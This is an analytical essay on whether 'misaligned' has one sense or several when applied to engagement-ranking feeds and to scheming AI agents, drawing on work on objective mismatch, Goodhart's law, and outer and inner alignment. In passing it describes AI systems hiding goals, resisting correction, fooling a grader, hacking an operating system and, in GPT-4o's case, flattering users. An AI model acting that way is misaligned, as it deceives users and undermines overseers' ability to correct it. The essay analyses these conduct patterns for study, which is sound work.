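Another test puts both uses into one sentence. If a word has to have two meanings at once, the sentence often sounds like a joke. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* (Liebesman and Magidor, 2022) quotes two examples from the philosophers John Hawthorne and Ernie Lepore. Saying of a man who has lost weight that "he is light and so is the color of his hair" sounds like a pun, but "He is healthy and so is the food he prepares for his family" does not.

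Some people will think the sentence "The feed and the scheming model are both misaligned" is false or unfair to the feed, but it doesn't sound like a pun. (A scheming model is one that hides its goals from the people who run it.) The two uses of "misaligned" therefore seem closer than the two meanings of "light". They could still have different senses, because "healthy" can also describe people and food in one sentence without sounding like a pun, and philosophers usually say it has a different sense for each.

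Liebesman and Magidor think the test is better than such examples suggest. "The book on the shelf is a bestseller" sounds fine, even though it seems to use "book" for both a physical copy and a text. They reply that a text can also be on a shelf, though in a different way from a copy, so "book" may have only one sense in that sentence. Someone who thinks alignment is a relation could similarly say that a feed and a scheming model are misaligned in the same sense, though in different ways.

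Car wheels are a harder case for this view. "The feed and my front wheels are both misaligned" sounds like a joke, which suggests that "misaligned" means something different for wheels than for feeds. But the sentence might sound like a joke for another reason. Liebesman and Magidor point out that it is also odd to say that *War and Peace* is well written and so is my last e-mail. "Well written" means the same thing both times, and the sentence is odd only because it mentions a great novel and an e-mail together.

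### Which inferences survive?

Calling a capable agent misaligned may also lead listeners to expect it to hide its objective (the fear that Jha and colleagues trace), resist correction, and keep pursuing its objective in a new setting. An ordinary ranking model doesn't behave in most of these ways.

| What one may infer | Capable agent with the wrong goals | Ranking model like X's |
|---|---|---|
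| It may resist correction | Yes, because correction would interfere with its goals | No, it ranks by whatever weights engineers give it |
| It may hide its aims | Yes, while people could still stop it | No, its scores don't depend on who is checking |
| It may pursue its aims in new settings | Yes, by new means if necessary | Only by repeating the same calculation on similar data |
| It may do more harm as it gets better at its task | Yes | Yes, as when better predictions put the parking complaint above the sunset |

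A feed can seem to resist correction without being an opponent. The sleep reminders backfired, and a cure for clickbait may make addiction worse, but better evidence about users and another imperfect proxy are enough to explain such results. Engineers might have to hide their plans from a real opponent, but they can discuss a better metric in front of a ranking model without any risk that it will prepare for the change.

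A system can also be hard to understand without hiding anything, though the two are easy to confuse. A preference that X's model had learned from data would be difficult to find, but to conceal it, the model would have to behave differently when it expected people to be watching. X's ranker receives no input indicating whether an auditor is present.

As for new settings, suppose X gave its ranker to an online shop. There would be no replies to predict, and the ranker wouldn't look for something else that served the same purpose. If X used it on another network where people post and reply in much the same way, it would probably favour posts that attract replies there too. So it is reasonable to expect similar trouble from the same formula in a similar place. (Recommenders that use reinforcement learning may be harder to assess on all these points.)

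The failed inferences don't show that "misaligned" is figurative when people apply it to feeds. Food can be literally healthy even though nobody infers from "healthy food" that it has a strong heart. The failed inferences also don't show that the word has two senses. A heavy lorry can run someone over and a heavy suitcase can't, but that is because one is a lorry, not because "heavy" changes its meaning. Likewise, the risk of resistance and concealment may come from being a capable agent with goals, and "misaligned" may add only that the goals are the wrong ones.

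### One general sense or two related ones

The tests therefore make it less likely that "misaligned" is a live metaphor, at least when the speaker has a particular mismatch in mind. They are also evidence against the word having two unrelated meanings, but they don't show whether it has one general sense or two related ones.

Aristotle suggested calling a word ambiguous only if no single definition covers all its uses. By this test, "uncle" is not ambiguous, because "a parent's brother" covers uncles on both sides of the family. "Bank" is ambiguous, because "financial institution or riverside" is two definitions joined by "or". Defining "misaligned" as "not fitting the standard that people judge it by" covers both the feed and the scheming model without an "or". But this definition leaves out motives, so Christiano would reject it as a definition of what he means. The Stanford Encyclopedia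 of Philosophy notes that the test's result depends partly on how strict we are about definitions.

Another test for ambiguity is whether we can both apply a word to something and deny that it applies without contradicting ourselves. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction, whereas "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but could be true of a riverside. Suppose someone says, "The feed is misaligned with its users, but it isn't misaligned with them, because it isn't trying to do anything." She might be using two senses of "misaligned", or she might be taking back the first half of her sentence. People who already disagree about whether feeds can be misaligned will probably disagree about how to read this sentence too.

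Liu warns that even if everyone agreed that "misaligned" had two senses, the distinction in language might not match a deep distinction in the world. "Fruit" and "vegetable" mark a difference that matters in a kitchen but don't correspond neatly to any division in nature. To find out whether the feed and the scheming model have the same kind of fault, people have to examine how each works.

### Which way the metaphor runs

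"Align" comes from a French verb for putting things in a line. People aligned physical objects long before they talked about aligning AI, so any metaphor in "misaligned AI" seems to extend a word about lines to motives. Calling a feed misaligned may even be closer to the original use, because a feed is a list of posts that one could compare with the order the user would have chosen on reflection.

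This history doesn't determine what the word means now, any more than the history of "mouth" shows that bottles don't really have mouths. Speakers have also learned the word in different contexts. Budde's work on the misalignment of performance measures belongs to a literature on pay, while Altman's phrase "misaligned AI" is much closer to the way people talk about AI safety.

Davidson gives an example of readers mistaking a literal claim for a metaphor. The poet John Donne wrote that our blood labours to beget "spirits", and modern readers almost always take the word metaphorically, but Donne believed that spirits were literally a thin, active part of the blood. Similarly, a reader who knows "misaligned" from discussions of scheming machines may hear a metaphor where an engineer meant only that a formula doesn't match a goal.

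### Strategic polysemy

Speakers can benefit from this sort of confusion. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) distinguish the innocent polysemy of ordinary language from strategic polysemy, in which speakers exploit a word's several meanings for money, influence or some other advantage. One of their examples is "alignment", which they argue suggests to the public and policymakers a moral harmony between AI systems and human values. In technical work, it usually means something much narrower, such as training a model on a record of people's preferences. A developer who announces progress on alignment can therefore seem to offer an ethical assurance while promising only a technical result.

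LaCroix and his colleagues call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting". It means using a technically redefined word in a way that evokes its familiar meaning, while being able to retreat to the technical meaning if someone objects. A researcher may sincerely intend only the technical meaning, but they think it still counts as glosslighting if the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward people for using the more exciting word.

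They are mainly concerned with language that makes AI sound impressive, but their argument also applies to complaints about AI. Suppose a campaigner tells legislators that social media feeds are misaligned AI, and the legislators imagine a machine plotting against its users. When an engineer objects, the campaigner says she meant only that the ranking formula doesn't match what users want in the long run. Someone who fears an AI takeover could use the same ambiguity in the other direction by citing feeds as proof that misaligned AI already exists. Feeds are evidence that people choose bad objectives, but ordinary ranking models are not examples of an AI that resists correction or hides its goals.

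LaCroix and colleagues also point out that when older AI systems, which followed explicit logical rules, did something their developers hadn't intended, people called it a bug. In a table of plainer alternatives to AI jargon, they suggest that "software bug" or "design defect" might still be adequate. One advantage of "bug" is that it doesn't lead people to attribute desires to the software, even though the word is itself a dead metaphor. But neither term suits the advertising company's feed, which works as intended. A critic still needs a way to say that the feed doesn't fit what its users want.

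The same table replaces "scheming" with "goal-conditioned text produced under certain prompts or incentives". If scheming is only that, the scheming model may have no more motives than the feed, and calling it misaligned may be just as figurative. However, the table describes an AI agent as a model with memory, tools and a way of selecting tasks. Such an agent can do more than produce text, and people can test whether it resists correction, whatever they call that behavior.

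In the 1970s, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested that they use a meaningless name such as G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something. We could do the same with "misaligned" and call a feed "G0034" if doing better on its objective makes its users less satisfied on reflection. Evidence that users regret their evenings on the app would be just as relevant to whether the feed is G0034. But calling the feed "G0034" gives no reason to think that it might try to stop people from switching it off.

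### Stating the sense

The natural reply is that a word with several senses is harmless if the speaker makes clear which one she means. In "I want to see you duck", for example, "duck" clearly doesn't mean the bird. Sterner (2022), in *Explaining ambiguity in scientific language*, argues that multiple meanings can help science as well as harm it, depending on the context. A general ban on calling feeds misaligned would therefore go too far.

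The effect of an ambiguous word depends, however, on who is listening. Making Science Public's blog post *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (2026) describes a woman who asked workmen about to remove her office door to wait while she took her clothes off. She meant the coat hanging on the door, and everyone laughed. The post contrasts this with a case where a powerful speaker knows both meanings of a word and the audience knows only one. A legislator listening to a technology executive may be in that audience's position.

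Jha and colleagues recommend more specific terms, partly because officials have to act on these words. The European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent, but its discussion of audits doesn't distinguish between kinds of alignment. Officials worried about social harms might end up testing whether a model can copy itself, while officials who fear a takeover might test for demographic bias. An auditor who is told that a feed is "misaligned with what its users want on reflection", rather than just "misaligned", at least knows to ask users.

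LaCroix and his colleagues doubt that scare quotes, caveats and footnotes are enough, since people can be expected to take the word in its everyday sense anyway. They are probably right about footnotes, since headlines rarely include them. The objection is weaker when a few words in the sentence itself clarify the term, and they themselves advise replacing or clarifying such terms when speaking to outsiders. But even when a speaker names the standard, listeners may still think that the feed has aims of its own. Altman's standard was clear, but his remark that the algorithms understand their users encourages this impression. He could have avoided some of the confusion by adding that a feed can fail people without wanting anything.

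## The view that it names a separate thing, objective mismatch

A lift stuck between floors also fails people without wanting anything, and nobody calls it misaligned. Anyone who thinks "misaligned" has a separate sense for feeds therefore has to explain how a feed differs from a stuck lift. The usual answer is that the lift is bad at its job, whereas the feed may be very good at a job that doesn't serve its users. Lerman writes that functional misalignment "is not a prediction error". A system that perfectly predicted which posts would get the most engagement, and then showed them, would have succeeded at the task its developers gave it.

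### Where the mismatch comes from

Lerman proposes three mechanisms behind functional misalignment, the mismatch between what a platform's algorithms optimize and the goals they should serve.

Platforms learn from what they can observe. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic responses from slower, deliberate judgment. Lerman argues that the fast responses are more frequent and vary less between users, so they are easier to predict, and a model trained on clicks mostly learns about them. Someone may click on a quarrel between strangers within half a second and decide an hour later that it was a waste of time, but the platform records only the click.

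Feedback loops make this worse, because small early differences can grow as each version of the feed learns from reactions to the last one. Lerman's example is MusicLab, an experiment in which participants rated songs by unknown artists from a list ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to do well early moved up the list and so attracted more listeners. A few songs came to dominate, but popularity varied widely between runs with identical settings, and a song's quality, measured in a control group, was a poor guide to its success. (MusicLab had no personalization, so it is evidence about feedback and not about the pull of fast responses.)

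In the remaining mechanism, which is collective, millions of people using the same kind of feed learn what gets a reaction and post more of it. Lerman thinks hostility between political groups can grow this way even when every prediction about every user is accurate. She grants that researchers still dispute how far social media causes mental health problems, another harm she discusses.

These mechanisms plausibly explain how a mismatch arises, but none of them is essential to one. A bonus plan, for example, can reward the wrong repairs without any feedback loop. Lerman's definition is also rather broad, because almost every objective differs systematically from the goal behind it. The university department that counted publications had such an objective from the beginning, and for a while its research improved. The definition can separate harmless differences from harmful ones only if it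 includes what happens to the standard as the process gets better at its objective.

### A proxy that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) state conditions under which the harm is certain in the model that Neth used for happiness and beauty, which was first presented in 2020. In this model, the world has several attributes that a person values, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a "robot" a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then takes the world through a series of possible states, and the proxy either reaches its maximum or rises without limit.

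If the process settles on one state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free resources that could go into an attribute the proxy does count. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled yet.

Suppose a feed has 100 places to fill, a of them with catchy videos and b with posts from friends, so that a + b = 100. The user's welfare is √a + √b, so each additional item of either kind adds less than the one before. The feed's objective is a alone, and a starts at 25.

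| Catchy videos (a) | Posts from friends (b) | Welfare (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 13.66 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 60 | 40 | 14.07 |
| 75 | 25 | 13.66 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

At the start, one more video raises welfare by about 0.10 and losing a friend's post lowers it by about 0.06, so the user gains from the exchange. At a = 50 the two amounts are equal, and each exchange after that lowers welfare. The process still continues until b runs out, whereas Baker's mechanic stopped when the bonus was no longer worth his effort.

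The mismatch begins at a = 50, because from there on, doing better on the objective makes the user worse off. But the user does not become worse off than at the start until a passes 75. At a = 60, for example, the user is better off than with the original feed, but would be better off still if the feed did slightly worse at its task. The Netflix engineer who said that people prefer recommendations to a random selection may have been describing a feed between 50 and 75.

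Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, post diversity and community well-being. The limited resources are the user's attention and screen space. The feed starts in chronological or random order, so diversity and well-being are high at first. The designers then optimize for revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing eventually happens if the proxy contains any other pair of attributes.

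### How bad it can get

In the feed with 100 places, welfare never drops below 10, because the number of friends' posts can't drop below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about losses without such a limit. It assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (More exactly, for any level of welfare u, the set of possible states with welfare of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded.) Under this assumption, for any level of welfare, optimization will end at or below that level if at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

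Neth's example of happiness and beauty meets the first condition. The total stopped at about 4.25 only because beauty couldn't fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −100, happiness would rise only to about 4.32, and the total would be about −95.7.

The first condition matters too. If the welfare of the feed's user were simply a + b and there were no floors, replacing friends' posts with videos would leave welfare at 100 however far it went. The feed would be optimizing for something useless, but nobody would be worse off.

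The proof also shows why the theorem doesn't depend on a motive. Among all states with welfare of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. If an attribute missing from the proxy can fall below its level in that state, lowering it frees resources that can push the proxy higher. So any process that raises the proxy as high as it will go must at some point leave the states with welfare of at least u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say they treat the robot as "a black box", and the only preferences in the proof are the person's. They call the robot an agent, but the theorem would apply equally to a company that kept promoting whichever managers had the highest sales.

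The theorem has little bearing, however, on processes that stop early. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) looks for a common mechanism behind failures of this kind in schools, markets, brains and machine learning. In an interview with the University of Bonn (2023) about the article, the researchers concluded that using a proxy always creates pressure away from the goal, but that this pressure doesn't necessarily make the proxy useless. A firm whose internal targets led it to make unusable products would go out of business, so its managers have a reason to watch the targets. Competition gives feeds less protection, because a company loses business when its users leave, but not when they stay and regret it.

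### Lowering the standard and failing to raise it

The definition of objective mismatch covers cases where the standard falls and cases where it only stops rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a narrower concept, "overoptimization", which can mean only a range in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, offer finer distinctions. They represent optimization as selection, without specifying what does the selecting. Suppose a company shows only videos whose scores are above some threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. Goodhart's law has no effect if the average value of the remaining videos approaches the highest possible value and the score remains a useful guide to which of them are better. They call the effect benign if the average still approaches its maximum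 but the score stops being a useful guide, weak if the average stays short of the maximum, and strong if it sinks towards the minimum.

Which of these happens depends on what the score contains besides value. Suppose each video's score is its value to viewers plus its power to shock them, and that extremely shocking videos are much more common than extremely valuable ones. Nearly all the videos with the very highest scores will then have those scores because they are shocking. If shock and value are unrelated, raising the threshold eventually stops improving the selected videos, and if shocking videos also tend to be worse, raising it makes the selection worse. Objective mismatch includes both outcomes, though the first counts only once value has stopped rising.

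One drawback of including the milder cases is that "misaligned" sounds like a strong word for a metric that has merely stopped helping. But a company that spent three years raising clicks without making its users more satisfied would have reason to doubt its objective, even if nobody had been hurt.

### Bad outcomes with and without a mismatch

A feed can do harm for reasons unrelated to its objective. Suppose a classifier mistakes a graphic video for a cookery lesson and the feed shows it to children. If the company's formula already gives such videos a large penalty, a more accurate classifier would both raise the feed's score and protect the children. Jha and colleagues call such cases harms from incompetence and contrast them with harms from "misdirected competence". One can tell them apart by asking whether the harm would shrink or grow if the system got better at what it already does.

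*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes harm caused by optimization from harm caused by misuse, unreliable execution and failures of organization. So critics of a recommender feed can't infer from the harm alone that optimization caused it.

A mismatch can also exist without doing noticeable harm, as when an app with only forty users has a badly chosen formula. As the example with 100 places shows, a feed can pass the point where its objective and its users' welfare diverge and still leave those users better off than they were.

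Older classifications of AI disasters have no obvious place for a mismatch. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a common division into misuse, where the people involved wanted the bad outcome, misalignment, where the AI wanted it, and accident, where nobody in power wanted it but it happened through error. The advertising company's feed fits none of these, because the managers want revenue and don't care about the rest, the software wants nothing, and nobody has made an error. Grace found the three categories less helpful when she thought about particular scenarios. In one that she considered likely, AI would give people things they want at the expense of future resources they don't care about.

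### The hurricane objection

If a feed can be misaligned without motives, a hurricane arguably can be too, since hurricanes also do things people don't want, sometimes on a larger scale than any feed. *You Can't Align a Hurricane* (2026), a short essay, instead treats alignment as a form of coordination. People can make agreements with a nation and hold it responsible for breaking them, but they can only predict a hurricane and prepare for it. On this view, alignment would not apply to an ordinary ranking program either.

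A defender of objective mismatch can reply that a mismatch requires an optimization process, and that a hurricane isn't optimizing for the destruction of a town. This reply needs a test for optimization that doesn't refer to motives. Alex Flint, who writes about AI alignment, proposes one in the essay *The ground of optimization*. By his test, a system is optimizing if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way.

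Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the later steps correct it and the answer is the same. A tree is another example. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree keeps growing towards its full size, though with a different shape. A satellite doesn't qualify, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. Billiard balls don't qualify either, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Flint sets aside the question of whether a tree can really be optimizing if it has no intention to grow, because the definition doesn't depend on it.

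By this test, a hurricane that flattens a town was not optimizing for that result. If something had pushed it fifty miles to the east, it would have hit another stretch of coast or gone out to sea, and, as with the satellite, nothing would have brought it back.

A feed does return to its target, but only if the system is taken to include more than the predictor. Flint denies that a program which recognizes faces in a single pass through a neural network is an optimizing system, and X's predictor alone looks much the same. The whole system also includes the logs, the training runs, the users and the staff who compare versions. If an update slightly damages the predictor, further training tends to repair it. If a new version lowers the company's metric, the staff go back to the old one. Flint similarly counts builders, bricks and building site as one system that moves towards a finished house,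 even if someone removes a wall during the night. The staff at X have motives, but the test doesn't require any of them to want what the feed does to its users.

Flint's definition covers more than feeds and trees. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley will still get there after a nudge, so it counts as an optimizing system, though a weak one. A hurricane also tends to recover its spinning shape after small disturbances, so it may be a weak optimizing system for that shape, which people would certainly prefer it not to have. Requiring optimization therefore answers the objection about the town but not every version of it.

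Flint also describes some optimizing systems as "retargetable", meaning that a very small change gives them a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot move a vase to another room, but no such change will make the ball roll to a different place. X's ranking formula is easy to retarget, since engineers only have to edit some numbers. If objective mismatch applies only to processes whose objective people set, or could feasibly reset, it no longer covers hurricanes and rolling balls. This restriction makes sense because a complaint about mismatch is a complaint about the choice of objective, and no one chose a hurricane's objective. Markets are a harder case, since no one sets an objective for a market as a whole.

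### Fixing the standard in advance

Gerrit Großmann raises a different objection in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. If people infer misalignment from harm, he argues, the word becomes a "catch-all explanation for failure" that nobody can test, because intentions are vague enough that almost any bad result can be called unintended afterwards. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer in 2000 and might reasonably have seemed aligned, given what people knew then. If transformers did severe harm decades later, people who judged by consequences would have to call the system misaligned in retrospect. Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time.

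This is a serious problem for loose complaints about feeds. Someone who sees that teenagers are unhappy and also use social media may easily conclude that the feed is misaligned with them, and no later finding could count against that conclusion.

But a claim of objective mismatch doesn't have to take this form. A critic can state beforehand which objective and standard she means, how far the objective will rise and when she will check. She might predict that if X doubles the weight on replies and predicted replies go up, the share of users who say three months later that their time on the app was well spent will fall or stay the same. A company could test this on two random groups, only one of which gets the new weight. If the share rises in that group, she was wrong about that change. A recession during the test would affect both groups, so its effects would not be mistaken for the feed's.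 Großmann himself accepts that alignment with a target specified in advance is testable in principle.

The critic has to state how far the objective will rise because the answer can depend on it. In the example with 100 places, a test of moving from 25 videos to 50 would show that the proxy served users well, while a test of moving from 50 to 75 would show the reverse. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance for general-purpose AI systems, and conclude that there should be a limit on how far developers optimize them. The turning point is probably just as hard to locate for feeds, because there is no formula for users' welfare. If so, critics can't calculate where a mismatch begins, but a company can still find out whether it has gone too far by giving some users a feed that does slightly worse on the objective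 and checking whether they are better off.

A deeper difficulty is that the feed may change the standard, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". Suppose a man with no interest in gambling sees so many gambling videos that he comes to want them, even on reflection. The feed is now serving him well by his new preferences. The critic could judge the feed by the man's original preferences, but then a feed that had taught him to love opera would also count as a failure. Fixing the standard in advance stops people from redrawing it to suit the result, but they still have to decide which standard to fix.

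### How far it resembles misalignment in agents

Objective mismatch, like the misalignment of capable agents, gets worse with competence. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI system whose objective depends only on outcomes will produce a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would just fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary score might rearrange the world to raise it. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces something valuable, much as stopping at 50 videos did. They also note that most known cases of systems exploiting flaws in their objectives have been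 harmless.

Some definitions of AI misalignment already cover both agents and processes without agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares several definitions, including Richard Ngo and Adam Bales's, which is based on an agent's goals, and Leonard Dung's, which calls a model aligned if it "pursues goals, has values or optimizes an objective function" that corresponds to what people want it to have. The "or" in Dung's definition is what one would expect if the definition joins two related senses.

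The best argument for treating objective mismatch as a separate sense is that a mismatch and bad motives can each occur without the other. The advertising company's feed is mismatched with its users' welfare but has no bad motives. Christiano's imagined AI that buys oranges only to keep its operator's trust has bad motives, but for now, the better it is at buying oranges, the happier its operator will be. An assistant who sincerely wants to help but judges success by the number of thank-you notes could create a mismatch despite having good motives.

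Objective mismatch is also narrower than the relation that some people think "misaligned" always describes. A bus timetable can be misaligned with school hours even if no process is improving it by any measure, and in that case there is no objective mismatch. People who call a feed misaligned may sometimes mean only that it, like the timetable, doesn't fit. Objective mismatch is therefore partly a proposal for what they could mean if they want to make a claim that others can test.

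A mismatch has no tendency to resist correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining from an incomplete proxy by replacing it at regular intervals, provided that the system doesn't waste resources or change the world too fast for the person to react. They add that the system must not hinder the person from changing the proxy. Engineers can assume that a ranking formula meets this last condition, although their employer may not let them make the change. They couldn't assume this of an agent that wanted to keep its objective.

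## Whether a loss function or a training process can be misaligned

Unlike a ranking formula, a loss function scores a model only during training. If the trained model later does harm, the fault might lie in the loss function, in what the model learned, or in another part of the training. AI safety researchers use the terms "outer" and "inner" alignment to distinguish some of these faults, but they disagree about whether a loss function can be aligned with anything.

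### Outer and inner alignment

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues distinguish what people have optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible caps and chose one that worked, but the cap itself does no searching. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents. This is stricter than Flint's test, which a growing tree passes.

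Training is an optimizer in this strict sense, since it searches through possible settings of a model's internal numbers. The trained model is an optimizer only if it also does its own searching. Such a model has an objective that its programmers never wrote down and that may differ from the loss function. The outer alignment problem is to make the loss function match what the programmers intend. The inner alignment problem is to make the model's own objective match the loss function.

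Suppose developers train a program to find its way through mazes and reward it only when it reaches a door. Every door in training is red. They then test it in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. If it skillfully finds its way to the red objects, inner alignment has failed, even though the reward matched what the developers wanted. If they had instead wanted the program to leave the maze, and some doors led to cupboards, the reward itself would have been wrong and outer alignment would have failed.

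Outer alignment, defined this way, compares a formula with what the programmers intended, much as Baker compares a bonus metric with an owner's aims. Only the programmers need to want something. Inner alignment requires the model itself to have an objective, and many models may not have one. Evan Hubinger, the first author, guessed in an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, was mostly a collection of rules of thumb. It behaved as if it wanted to win, but he doubted that it represented winning as a goal. If X's ranking model is similar, people can ask about its outer alignment but not its inner alignment.

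### "Trying" returns

Hubinger later found the 2019 wording too vague. If a loss function has to be "aligned" with a goal, must it be an exact rescaling of that goal? He thought that was a very high bar. He proposed a test based on the models that do best on the loss:

A loss function is outer aligned at optimum if every model with the lowest possible loss is trying to do what we want.

No real model reaches the lowest possible loss on everything. Hubinger considered models that do because he thought Goodhart's law was less likely to cause trouble if even those models were safe. He granted that things could still go wrong before a model reached that optimum. In the example of the feed with 100 places, the objective fails this kind of test because its optimum is a feed with no posts from friends, even though the first 25 exchanges helped the user.

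One reader asked why the definition uses the word "trying", since a perfect model would surely succeed. Hubinger replied that he was happy with a model that only tried. He favoured training a model to imitate people who could consult the model itself, and a perfect imitation would make the same mistakes as those people. He still wanted to call the loss function for this training aligned, so he needed a definition that allows for honest mistakes, as Christiano's intent alignment does.

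On Hubinger's definition, a loss function can be literally aligned or misaligned, but only because of the motives of the models that minimize it. Food likewise counts as healthy because of what it does for the people who eat it.

Hubinger's revised definitions in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (November 2020) refer less directly to motives. He still calls a loss function outer aligned if all the models that do best on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, are intent aligned. But he now defines intent alignment by a model's "behavioral objective", roughly the goal that its behaviour seems to serve. As Hubinger and colleagues had pointed out, even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, though it may just be to behave like a bottle cap. The revised definition can therefore cover a model with no inner goal, if its behaviour suggests a goal clearly enough to assess.

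Whether a loss function counts as aligned can depend on the rest of the training setup. Hubinger noted that within a particular training scheme, one could call a loss function aligned if the scheme produces aligned models when it uses that function. But then a different network or different data might change the verdict. *Formal inner alignment prospectus* concludes that the objective, the training data and any prior (the assumptions a learner starts with) have to be treated as a unit, because a change in one can be equivalent to a change in another. Hubinger meant his "at optimum" definition to avoid this dependence by considering only perfect models.

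### Two models with the same outputs

A commenter objected that no loss function could pass Hubinger's test. For any model that performs optimally, there could be a second model that is identical except that it hacks the operating system before answering. Both models give the same answer to every question, so a loss function that depends only on answers must give them the same score. The second model is therefore also optimal, even though it isn't trying to do what we want. The commenter allowed an exception for loss functions that no model performs optimally on, and possibly another for those that depend on something besides the answers.

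Hubinger answered that he would count anything a model receives or sends, through any channel, as input or output. The hacking would then be an output, so the two models would no longer be the same.

This answer seems incomplete. Counting the hack as an output makes the models different, but they still get the same loss unless the loss function penalizes the hack. Real loss functions usually score very little of what a program does. The usual loss for a predictor like X's depends only on the predicted probability and whether the user commented. If one version of the predictor also sent users' private messages to a stranger, its loss would be the same. So either the definition concerns an idealized loss function that scores every effect a model has, or the commenter is right that ordinary loss functions don't meet it.

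Failing the definition may not matter much, because it covers every optimal model, however unlikely, and a developer mostly needs to know which model the training will produce. Nobody expects training on comments to produce a predictor that also steals messages, for example, because nothing in the training favours one.

### Turner's objection

The alignment researcher Alex Turner goes further. He thinks that talk of "aligned" loss functions encourages bad habits of thought at best and is nonsense at worst. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he separates four things that people mean when they talk about loss:

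| What "loss" refers to | Example | Turner's advice |
|---|---|---|
| A computation that a machine runs during training | The loss changed the network's numbers | Keep |
| A mathematical formula | The loss rises smoothly as the predictions get worse | Keep |
| Something that represents a goal or is aligned with it | This loss is aligned with writing good novels | Drop |
| Something an agent cares about | The agent wants a low loss | Say exactly what it cares about |

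Turner asks what he should expect if someone tells him that a loss function is perfectly aligned with writing good novels. It could mean that a machine can get a low loss only by actually writing a good novel. It could mean that, in some idealized version of the problem, the formula gives its best scores to text from good novels. Or it could mean that training with this loss produces a model that people can easily prompt to write good novels. If a machine could get a low loss by tampering with the number that records it, the first claim would be false, but the other two could still be true.

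He prefers to think of a loss function as a chisel. It shapes a network through many small changes, and a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. These early treats reward something the trainer doesn't want for its own sake, but they are the right treats to give because they lead to the dog standing.

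The objection identifies a real ambiguity, but the dog example suggests a claim that the objection doesn't refute. If the trainer never stopped rewarding lifted paws, the dog would keep getting better at lifting them and might never learn to stand. A critic could then say that the treats have an objective mismatch with standing from that point on, without supposing that treats represent anything. This claim concerns what happens to the standard as training continues, and the trainer could test it by changing the reward and watching the dog.

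Turner is also criticizing a particular plan, which is to write a loss function that captures what people want extremely well and then train an AI to care only about scoring well on it. He thinks this sets the AI against its grader. For example, an agent that cares about how many diamonds a plan seems to produce will look for plans that fool whoever is counting, while an agent that cares about the diamonds themselves has no reason to. He adds that he is not equally critical of everything people have called outer or inner alignment. Christiano, whose description of the plan Turner quotes, also doubted that one could look at a system and say which part was outer alignment and which was inner.

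The chisel comparison works less well for feeds. A ranking formula stays in use after training, so if it doesn't match what users want, the mismatch directly affects what they see, with no further learning in between. Turner's argument therefore gives little reason to stop calling ranking formulas misaligned, even if he is right about loss functions.

He also makes some concessions about loss functions. For chess, he thinks it is fine to reward a program for winning without worrying about what it learns from each reward, because the board is fully visible and the rules determine who has won. Rohin Shah has compared the idea that training optimizes a network for reward to Newtonian mechanics, and the chisel view to quantum mechanics, because the chisel view is more accurate but harder to reason with. Turner also agrees that, other things being equal, it is better to reward an AI for good behaviour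 than for bad. A developer who says "our reward is misaligned" may mean only that it sometimes rewards bad behaviour, which is a meaningful claim.

### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

OpenAI had this kind of problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

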